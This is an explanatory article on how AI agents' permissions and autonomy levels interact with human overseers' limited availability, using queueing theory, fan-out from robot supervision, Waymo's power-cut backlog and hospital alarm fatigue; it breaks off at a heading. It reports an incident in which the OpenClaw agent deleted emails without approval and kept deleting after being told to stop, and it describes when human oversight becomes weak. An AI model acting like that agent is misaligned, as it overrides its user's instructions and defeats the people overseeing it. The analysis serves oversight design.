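# Matching an AI agent's autonomy to the availability of its human overseers

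## Agents, permissions and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A person sets the task, and a language model works on it by repeating three steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, lists these steps as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Human oversight means that people approve some of the agent's actions beforehand, watch others as they happen, and can stop the agent. These overseers have working hours and other requests to answer, and they get tired. An agent has none of these limits, and an organisation can run many copies of it at once. The human attention each action receives can therefore differ a great deal between a Tuesday morning and a Saturday night, even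 if the agent's settings have not changed.

### How permissions work

The model in an agent produces only text. When that text describes an action, a surrounding program called the harness either carries it out or blocks it. Permissions are the harness's rules about which actions the agent may take and which of those need a person's approval first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets users of its apps mark each action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked.

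*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where an agent can read logs and documentation, and edit files in the user's own project folders, without approval. The agent needs the user's approval to write anywhere else in the home directory or to submit a computing job. The limit on writing is there because an agent that could write freely in the home directory might change its own configuration, and with it its own permissions.

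Permissions in this sense combine two controls. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates an agent's agency, which depends on the tools it has, from its autonomy, which is how far its designers let it operate without the user. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The distinction matters when overseers are scarce, because a company can respond by taking tools away, which requires no one's attention, or by making more actions wait for approval, which can require a lot of it.

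### Approving beforehand, or watching

A human in the loop must approve an action before the agent takes it, while a human on the loop watches the agent act and can intervene. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build harnesses, describes three common patterns: approval before an action, review of the results afterwards, and escalation, where the agent runs freely until a risk signal (such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation) halts it and brings in a person. The review treats autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task and tool.

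An agent that needs approval for an action must wait when its overseer is absent, while an agent that is only monitored acts anyway, with nobody watching.

An overseer who is watching an agent may still be unable to stop it from where they are. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. She told it to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she said so. It started deleting, and continued after she told it to stop. She could not halt it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer. Time to intervene is the time from the start of a harmful action until a person has noticed, understood and stopped it, so hers included the time she took to reach the computer.

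Yue had meant to be in the loop, but her rule was an instruction in the conversation rather than a permission in the harness, and it seems to have been lost when the software condensed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. That left her on the loop, and she could not reach a stop control. Anthropic warns users of its own coding agent that a limit stated in conversation can be lost in the same way when the software condenses the transcript, and advises anyone who wants a hard guarantee to write a rule that denies the action.

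### One coding agent, from morning to night

A developer might start her day with the coding agent Claude Code in Manual mode, where it reads the files in her project freely but asks for her approval before most edits, shell commands and network requests. By mid-morning she might switch to a mode that accepts edits. The agent then changes, moves and even deletes files inside the working folder without asking, and she reviews the changes afterwards.

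After lunch she opens a new session. Unless she chooses otherwise, current versions start it in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in her place. It doesn't review reads and ordinary edits in the working folder. By default, the classifier lets the agent install packages that the project already declares and push its work to a branch of the repository. It blocks deployments to production, mass deletion in cloud storage, and the merging of code changes that no human has approved. The developer can lift some blocks if she is specific. To allow a forced push, which can overwrite history, she must name both the action and the branch. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in all, auto mode pauses and the agent goes back to asking her for approval. She can also write "ask" rules for actions such as pushes, and the agent then waits for her approval before taking them,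 even in auto mode.

A scheduled task in Anthropic's cloud can run after the user closes her laptop for the day. Every weeknight, such a task might read the new bug reports, label and assign them, and post a summary for the morning. An alert from a monitoring system at 3 a.m. can start another run, which investigates the error and opens a draft fix. Anthropic starts these runs in auto mode wherever that mode is available, so most actions that were allowed in the afternoon are also allowed at night.

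The difference appears when something needs a person. The developer's saved instructions set the task, but they cannot count as approval for any action during the run, so no one can lift a block on the spot. When an ask rule applies or the blocks reach their limit, a prompt appears in the run's session and stays there until somebody answers, which may well be hours later.

Other ways of running the same agent overnight give different results. Anthropic's desktop app runs a local task only while the computer is awake. If the computer sleeps through scheduled runs, the app skips them and starts a single catch-up run on waking, so a job meant for nine in the morning can begin at eleven at night. A local run that reaches a permission prompt stalls, unless the developer chose "always allow" for that action in advance. When a script launches Claude Code without choosing a mode or supplying approvals,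 the software denies any action that needs approval. The rules therefore depend on how the session began, and an unattended script faces stricter ones than an unattended cloud run, which gets roughly the same rules as a developer at her desk. Lecturers at UT Austin warn their students that unattended systems "have no one to ask" and that approval exists only where somebody builds it.

### Always-on agents

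An always-on agent carries on indefinitely, unlike a nightly task, which finishes. It keeps its context from one session to the next and acts "without direct supervision", in the words of Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026). The name is a little misleading, since the agent is idle, or "asleep" as engineers say, most of the time. A timer or an event, such as a message from another program, wakes it. It does a stretch of work called a run, saves a record of what happened, and goes idle again. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes the same design, in which agents persist for days, weeks or months and wake on demand.

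Anthropic names five parts around the model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions, and an outbox for the results. The inbox is a durable list of events for a worker program to pick up. Without it, two events that arrive together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. Consumer products have begun to work this way. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Duet handles tasks across a user's connected apps while their devices are off, and needs approval before certain actions.

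The engineering makes it very likely that an event at 3 a.m. will start some work, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is awake to answer an approval request at 3:05. Such requests will matter more as agents' work grows relative to their overseers' hours.

### Five roles for the user

The best-known way of grading an agent's autonomy is by what is left for the user to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels, each named for the user's role, and treat the choice among them as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A designer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. They illustrate all five levels with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The last column below is an inference from their descriptions and not part of their framework.

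| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do | With the user away |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Suggests searches, summarises and completes code on request | Direct the whole workflow | Little or no work happens |
| L2, collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edit the plan, take over at any time | The user's share stays undone, and nobody takes over if the agent goes wrong |
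| L3, consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Pause the agent, comment, request changes | The agent waits for advice or continues without it |
| L4, approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approve, refuse, supply passwords | Work stops at the obstacle, or the agent finds a way round |
| L5, observer | Makes every decision and works round obstacles itself | Read the logs, press an emergency off-switch | Work continues, with nobody at the switch |

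*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea vehicles remotely. The terms can be confusing because *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, also includes a scale on which "consultant" is the AI's role rather than the user's.

Every level assumes that someone is present and able to fill the user's role. This is obvious for an operator or a collaborator but easier to miss at L5, where the agent can work without anyone and nothing in its output shows whether the observer was present. The off-switch is the user's only control at that level, and it is useless while the person who should press it is asleep.

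Feng and colleagues worry that users at L4 will stop paying attention and rubber-stamp requests. But their proposed test of an agent's autonomy supplies a "standby user" who helps whenever the agent asks. They also propose certificates that would cap an agent's level based on its technical specification and operating environment. A certificate would need renewal when either changed. One could stretch "environment" to include the night shift, but their examples of changes are a new database tool and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. They allow the user to be another AI system, so a model could stand in when people are away, though it may not do the job as well.

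Some products already operate at the upper levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public information up to the end of 2025 to place 30 widely used agents on the scale. Chat assistants that take turns with the user were at L1 to L3, and browser agents were at L4 to L5. Business agents often ran at L3 to L5 once deployed, and on six platforms a new email or a database change could trigger them with no human involved in the task. The index found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but found none for four that act autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). If the documentation is complete, those four offer less control than L5, which includes an off-switch.

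### Oversight capacity

What the five levels leave out is how much overseeing the available people can do. Call this oversight capacity: the number of requests or agents that the people on duty can handle in a period while still catching errors at a stated rate. It depends on whether anyone is on duty, how soon they respond and how well they judge. For a single harmful action, the three multiply:

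*P(a person makes the right decision in time) = P(someone is on duty) × P(they respond in time, if on duty) × P(they judge correctly, if they respond)*

Capacity is then the largest load at which this product stays at or above the rate the organisation requires. Suppose, using invented figures, that on a weekday morning someone is certain to be at work, with a 90% chance of responding promptly and an 80% chance of judging correctly. The product is 72%. On a Sunday night, with a 50% chance that someone is at work, a 40% chance of a prompt response and a 70% chance of a correct judgement, it is 14%. No factor falls below 40%, but most of the protection is lost. Because the factors are multiplied, an excellent reviewer who is asleep contributes nothing, and neither does a prompt one who approves everything.

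For someone on the loop, "in time" means before the damage is done. For someone in the loop, the action waits for approval, so "in time" means before the delay becomes too disruptive. An unanswered approval request stops harmful and harmless actions alike, so the product measures the quality of human decisions rather than safety as a whole.

Judgement is the hardest factor to observe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure alone does not establish carelessness, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. The important measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, which cannot be calculated from the approval rate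 alone.

The rules described above for Claude Code and PegasusAI Studio depend on the tool, the folder, the mode and the kind of session, but not on who is on duty, how quickly that person has been answering, or how many requests they have already seen that day. Fixed permissions like these are easy to understand and check. If an organisation sets them for the hour of the week when oversight is weakest, it will be no less safe at any other hour, but the agent will be needlessly slow when reviewers are available. If it sets them for well-staffed hours, they will rely on reviewers even when none are available. Permissions could instead tighten as reviewers' capacity falls and loosen as it recovers, but someone would have to measure that capacity accurately.

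## How many requests and agents one person can handle

### Six agent hours for every human hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys, Slack activity and interviews with 17 employees. It reports that by August 2026 the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the company's research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026).

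The ratio depends on how hours are counted. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, says the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. They counted agent hours by adding up the sessions that employees had started themselves, including the work of any helper agents but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. A ratio of six to one therefore means 240 agent hours per employee per week. A week has 168 hours, so the average employee must have more than one agent working at once at least some of the time.

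This count excludes fleets of agents that run entirely on their own. With them included, agent hours passed human hours in March 2026, according to Dominguez. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, puts the crossover in May. Researchers quoted by the Guardian also questioned Anthropic's motives, since the company was expected to list its shares soon. Anthropic has not released the underlying data. Six to one is best read as an early figure from a company that has rebuilt its work around agents, not a typical one.

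Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the study also found agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, objects that measuring elapsed time counts someone who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck. The effect could be large. For example, if an agent works for two hours, waits two hours for replies during the day, and then waits 16 hours overnight, it has spent 90% of the elapsed time waiting, but only 50% if the night is excluded.

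The 30-minute cut-off removes such nights from the agent hours, so the objection does not affect the six-to-one ratio. It may still affect the 80% figure, because the Korean summary gives the cut-off as part of the definition of agent hours, while Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the 80% as a share of elapsed time. If the cut-off applies to both, nearly all the waiting happened while people were at work or only briefly away. If it applies only to agent hours, much of the waiting could have happened while people were asleep, which would weaken the claim that attention is scarce during the working day.

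Agents were waiting for approval, but also for people to give instructions, confirm results or say what to do next, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report. An agent that has finished its task and sits idle until its user thinks of another may cost the company very little. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

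The reading-time estimates are better evidence that people cannot keep up. The researchers converted the output of interactive sessions into words, at 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a model produces), and assumed a person reads 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of staff.

| Department | Hours needed to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
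|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer reading day and night would need two and a half weeks to get through one week's output. Nobody has to read all of it, because much of what a coding agent writes is intermediate work that a test can check. But the estimate covers only reading, and a reviewer also has to work out whether an action is safe.

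Individual exchanges are long too. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each user prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take almost ten minutes to read. The people best able to judge an agent's work also have more of it to review per prompt. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert, each prompt led to an average of 12 actions and 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

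Anthropic's employees have responded by building monitoring tools, writing standing instructions and setting agents to review other agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the researchers got it by running a classifier over 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so it measures a share of Claude use instead.

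### How a queue of requests grows

Reading time gives a rough ceiling on how much one person can oversee. How long an agent waits for an answer depends on how close the reviewer is to being fully busy. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, quantifies this relationship.

Let λ be the number of approval requests that arrive per hour, μ the number that one reviewer can answer per hour when busy, and c the number of reviewers. Utilisation, the share of the reviewers' working time that requests take up, is then

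*ρ = λ/(cμ)*

With one reviewer, consider how often the number of open requests (including the one under review) goes up and down. Write pₙ for the share of time that exactly n requests are open. Over a long period the number must rise from n to n+1 as often as it falls back from n+1 to n, so λpₙ = μpₙ₊₁. Each share is therefore ρ times the one before it, and since the shares add up to 1, pₙ = (1−ρ)ρⁿ. The average number of open requests works out at ρ/(1−ρ), which is the same as λ/(μ−λ). By Little's law, a general result about queues, this average equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time that a request stays open. Dividing by λ gives the mean time from a request's arrival to its answer:

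*W = 1/(μ−λ)*

The mean time to an answer depends on the reviewer's spare capacity, μ − λ. When that capacity halves, the mean time doubles.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, gives a formula for the mean wait before a review begins when several reviewers share one queue. The wait is the probability that all reviewers are busy when a request arrives, divided by cμ−λ. Here c is the number of reviewers, μ is the average number of requests a reviewer can handle per unit of time, and λ is the average number that arrive in that time. The formula doesn't include the time for the review itself.

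Suppose a review takes two minutes on average, so one person can answer 30 requests an hour. The last column of the table assumes that an answer is useful only if it comes within ten minutes.

| Reviewers | Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to an answer | Answers within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 92% |
| 1 | 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 63% |
| 1 | 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 39% |
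| 1 | 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 15% |
| 3 | 24 | 27% | about 2 minutes | 99% |

Going from 15 requests an hour to 24 adds six minutes to the mean, while going from 27 to 29 adds forty. At 30 an hour the backlog keeps growing, so the average never stabilizes. The last column shows the probability that a person on duty responds in time, which is the second factor in the earlier formula for oversight capacity. This probability falls sharply well before the reviewer runs out of free time.

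An organisation controls most of what goes into λ: the number of agents, how many actions each takes, and the escalation rate (the share of actions that go to a person). If each agent takes 60 actions an hour and sends 5% of them for approval, it makes three requests an hour. Suppose one reviewer with eight of these agents, and so 24 requests an hour, answers in ten minutes on average. A ninth agent doubles the average response time to 20 minutes, and with a tenth the reviewer can no longer keep up. Raising the escalation rate from 5% to 6% would have almost the same effect as adding two agents to the original eight, although most people would see it as a small tightening of the rules.

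*SARC* compares the wait for review with the time during which someone can still undo the action without growing costs. If the wait is longer, a person is formally involved but cannot help. An organisation that has measured the arrival and review rates could make this comparison for each type of action before it deploys an agent.

Reviewers who share a queue can answer requests much faster. Three reviewers who split 72 requests an hour are each busy 80% of the time, the same as the single reviewer with 24. But if any of the three can take any request, the mean time to an answer is about four minutes instead of ten, because a request waits only when all three are busy. The gain disappears if each agent's requests must go to the one person who knows the project, which is how most developers use coding agents today.

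### When the assumptions fail

The table assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, which means they vary widely around their mean. If every review took exactly two minutes, a reviewer with 24 requests an hour would answer in six minutes on average rather than ten. If most reviews took seconds and a few took half an hour, the average answer would take well over ten minutes, because the long reviews would delay every request behind them.

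Bursts do more damage, and a reviewer needs spare capacity to recover from them, even if it looks wasteful on an ordinary day. Say a reviewer who can handle 30 requests an hour normally gets 24, but gets 45 in one hour because a shared service has failed and every agent has run into the same error. At the end of that hour, about 15 more requests are waiting than usual. The reviewer can handle only six extra an hour, so clearing them takes another two and a half hours. If the reviewer normally got 15 requests an hour, clearing the same backlog would take one hour.

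The order in which a person answers requests also matters. The formulas treat all requests alike, and agents seem to do much the same. Hochstein quotes an engineer at Anthropic who compared the agents to children who raise the same alarm over a juice box they want opened as over a bleeding finger. If the person answers requests in order of arrival, an urgent one has to wait behind any trivial ones that came first.

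People also change how they work when a queue builds up. *Queue & AI* (2026), which applies queueing theory to people who check AI output, argues that careful checking causes more delay when the queue is congested, because each extra minute on one item holds up all the others. In the example above, a reviewer with 27 requests an hour who shortened each review from two minutes to one would cut the mean time to an answer from 20 minutes to under two. Reviewers would therefore be strongly tempted to spend less time on each request, and a dashboard that tracks response times would show the change as an improvement.

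A reviewer who hurries loses some of the time saved to rework. *Queue & AI* treats missed errors as new requests that join the same queue later. If one in ten answers leads to a further request, 27 new requests an hour become 30, and a reviewer who could barely handle 27 falls behind. The paper concludes that AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its output and repairing its mistakes together take less human time than doing the work by hand.

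None of these formulas includes the catch rate, the share of bad requests that a reviewer catches, so a person who approves everything in five seconds counts as an excellent reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that people tire as requests mount up, so sending them more can make the system less safe. A staffing plan based only on these formulas will overestimate how many requests a person can review well.

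### Fan-out

Researchers who study robots approached the same problem from the other side, by asking how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) calls this number fan-out. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person needs to get it back on track:

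*Fan-out = NT/IT + 1*

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, its user can look after ten others while it works, so fan-out, the number of agents one person can handle, is 11. A better model can raise fan-out by lengthening the time an agent can work alone (its neglect time), and a clearer approval screen can raise it by shortening each interaction.

An agent's permissions determine when its neglect time ends. With a human in the loop, it ends at the next approval request, which is easy to find in a log. With a human on the loop, it ends when the agent starts to do something unacceptable. People may not notice when this happens, so they can easily overestimate how long the agent can safely go without attention.

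Fan-out is also one explanation of how agents can be busy and idle at once. Suppose someone starts 50 of the agents described above, each of which works for 20 minutes and then waits for a two-minute review. The reviewer can release 30 agents an hour, so only about ten are working at any moment. The other 40 are waiting or under review, which means the agents spend 80% of their time not working. This matches Anthropic's figure, but only because of the numbers chosen here. Starting 50 agents instead of 11 produces almost no extra work.

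This queue cannot grow without limit because an agent makes no new requests while it waits. The formulas in the previous section apply to agents that move on to other tasks while a request is open, or that wake whenever a new event arrives.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), argued that fan-out is too optimistic because it leaves out the time that a vehicle spends waiting for its operator. They identified several causes. The operator has to remember what this vehicle was doing before they can decide anything. They may be busy with another vehicle. Or they may have lost track of the situation and not realise that the vehicle needs them. Adding these waiting times (WT) gives

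*Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1*

In the example, three minutes of waiting per interaction would cut fan-out from 11 to five.

Cummings and Mitchell estimated the waits from a simulation in which one person supervised four uncrewed aircraft at different levels of automation. Including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the biggest cause was operators losing track of what was going on. Capacity still fell by 36% when the system acted on its own unless the operator objected. This arrangement, which is close to a human on the loop, removes most of the queue for approvals, but the operator still has to notice that something is wrong.

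This last kind of delay should be less of a problem for agents with a human in the loop, because an approval prompt alerts the person. Remembering what the agent was doing is probably harder than it is with aircraft. A map can show an aircraft's position and heading, but a person who returns to a coding agent after half an hour may have thousands of words to catch up on.

### Experiments with several vehicles

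Cummings and Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation of missiles that flew themselves. Each participant monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets, while also handling secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation.

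Cummings and Guerlain concluded that operators perform significantly worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. They noted a similar pattern in air traffic control, where controllers managing 17 aircraft did worse than those managing 10 or 11.

A limit of 70 per cent of the reviewer's capacity is stricter than waiting times alone would suggest. A reviewer who can answer 30 requests an hour would receive at most 21, with a mean time to an answer of just under seven minutes, which many organisations would find acceptable. If each agent makes three requests an hour, the limit allows seven agents rather than nine.

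Later experiments help explain the decline. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings had 74 participants supervise a mixed set of simulated vehicles (*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, 2010). The busier the operators were, the longer vehicles waited for them to turn their attention to a problem. The simple queue leaves out this effect of being busy, since it assumes that a free reviewer starts on the next request at once.

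The number of prompts matters even when the software does most of the planning. Cummings, Clare and Hart's *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010) varied how often a system asked operators to consider a new plan. Frequent prompts raised operators' workload and worsened overall results. Operators who did not follow the system's timing tended to do worse, which accounted for some of the difference.

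Too little work also causes problems. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time, but so were some who did well: four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best looked back at the screen at intervals, which was enough to catch most of what mattered. An organisation that has one person watching a few agents that rarely need input at night should not assume that this person is paying attention.

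The 70% figure comes from simulated missions with a visual display, where operators knew that something would soon need their attention. People who review agents read text and code, often alongside their own work, and nobody has shown that their performance drops at the same point. It is also hard to measure how much of the time someone is busy when the work is thinking. Still, 70% is a reasonable starting point for a limit, and much better than planning for reviewers to be busy all the time.

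### Robotaxis and the San Francisco power cut

Robotaxi companies already operate at a large scale with a few people answering questions from many cars. A Waymo car drives itself, but in a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote assistance worker. The worker looks at the camera feeds and answers or suggests a path, but the car's software still decides how to drive.

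In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one worker for every 43 cars. If all the cars were on the road, each could take up about one minute of a worker's time per hour while keeping the workers below 70% utilisation.

Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its robotaxi business, had a more cautious ratio. In 2023 it reported one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. At that rate, by the basic fan-out formula, one person could have handled 25 to 50 cars. At Cruise's ratio, assistants would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time, which left a margin for waits and bursts. Such ratios are hard to compare because they depend on who counts as staff. The New York Times reported in the same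 year that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, a figure that covered far more than remote assistance.

An average ratio also doesn't account for times when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo cars stopped in the street, some at junctions, and the company suspended its service that evening.

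Waymo explained the failure three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The requests spiked and a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

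Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the figures here are invented to show how such a rule can fail. Suppose 500 cars each normally ask one question every two hours, and the company has enough staff to answer these 250 questions an hour at 70% utilisation. The staff can handle at most about 357 an hour. During a power cut, each car meets a dark signal every five minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five of them. That would produce 1,200 questions an hour if all the cars kept moving, but each car stays where it is while it waits for an answer, so the system settles with about 150 cars moving and 350 waiting.

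On an ordinary day these confirmations take almost no staff time, since few traffic signals are dark. The staffing was adequate as long as cars needed help mostly independently of one another, but the power cut made many need it at once. Software agents that share a cloud provider, a login system or a faulty update could also all begin asking for help at once.

Part of Waymo's planned remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It began giving all its cars information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less at dark junctions. Adding workers would also have helped, but answering all 1,200 questions an hour in the example at 70% utilisation would require almost five times the usual staff on duty, for an event that might happen once in several years.

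## How repeated alarms wear down the response

People who hear many alarms that turn out to mean nothing tend to answer later ones more slowly, or stop answering them. Researchers call this alarm fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where a monitor sounds when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. Queueing formulas leave out alarm fatigue.

A hospital patient's death in 2010 brought the problem to public attention in the United States. A monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, as Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recount in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*.

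The term "alarm fatigue" has more than one meaning. Drew and colleagues use it to mean that numerous alarms have desensitised the staff, which is a claim about the cause. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean only that staff respond more slowly and less often. A nurse might do that because she has learned that this alarm is usually wrong, because she believes the alarm but is busy with another patient, or because there is too much noise for her to register it. The remedy depends on the cause, since a more accurate monitor would do little for a nurse who has too much to do.

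### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

People often have good reason to distrust alarms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 10% of the safe ones. On average, it flags 4.5 dangerous actions and 99.5 safe ones, so only about 4% of its 104 flags are correct.

The share of alarms that are real is the positive predictive value, or PPV. If *b* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous actions that the detector flags, and *f* the share of safe actions that it flags, then

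*PPV = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))*

When *b* is tiny, the false alarms swamp the real ones even if *h* is perfect.

| Detector and setting | Flags per 1,000 actions | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 104 | 4.3% |
| Flags all five dangerous actions | about 105 | 4.8% |
| Flags 1% of safe actions instead of 10% | about 14 | 31% |
| 50 dangerous actions instead of five | 140 | 32% |
| No detector, every action needs approval | 1,000 | 0.5% |

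For half the flags to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one safe action in 220.

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) calls this the fail-safe approach. The rarer the danger, the more false alarms this approach produces for each real one.

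Alarms can be worth checking even when their PPV is low. If 4.3% of flags are real and a check always reveals the truth, checking is worthwhile whenever the potential harm is more than about 23 times as great as the burden of the check. Half a minute spent protecting a production database is easily justified. But the person doing the checking has to keep going through long runs of false alarms.

### Experiments on distrust and workload

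*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of subjects matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be real. The other 10% or so answered all or none, as someone who cared only about expected losses would do for alarms of a given kind.

Matching works badly when real alarms are rare. In the example above, a reviewer who could not tell real flags from false ones, and who blocked 4% of them, would stop about 4% of the dangerous actions, even though the detector flagged 90% of those actions.

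In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested distrust and workload separately in four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. Each participant did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm, alongside one or two other tasks. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real.

In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, most participants left a significant number unanswered. In the second, they could check each alarm against raw data, though this took time away from another task, and far fewer alarms went unanswered. Making the check more laborious did not change this result, but giving participants an additional task did. Distrust therefore seems to be most harmful when people cannot verify an alarm, and a heavy workload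 can interfere with verification even when the data is available.

Not all laboratory studies find that people respond less to unreliable alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) describes driving experiments in which participants ignored warnings whether or not they were reliable, and cites simulator studies in which compliance hardly varied with the rate of false alarms. Also, the lowest PPV that Manzey and colleagues tested was 10%, far above the 1% or less that some hospital wards face.

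### Overload or habit?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, their software showed them almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. If the clinicians were overloaded, those who received more reminders per visit should have accepted a smaller share of them. If they were paying less attention to reminders as they became familiar, acceptance should have peaked soon after a reminder's launch and then declined.

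The records fit the overload explanation better. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats for the same patient went with a 10% drop. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination, and by late in the season many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

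Competing work could still be a cause, even though the number of patients and visits made no difference. Annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when the reminder appeared, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. The effect of repeats is also compatible with learned distrust, since a reminder that a clinician has already considered and rejected is usually uninformative the second time.

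Six reminders are also too few to show whether people become less responsive over time. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors received alerts to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

The evidence is weakest for sensory overload. Zhu and colleagues interviewed 27 intensive-care nurses in southwest China, one of whom described becoming "immune to the alarm sounds". But the nurses also said that newcomers, who had not been on the unit long enough to tire of the alarms, sometimes missed one right beside them. Interviews cannot show how often either happens, and none of these studies separates the effects of noise, distrust and workload.

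### What happens on hospital wards

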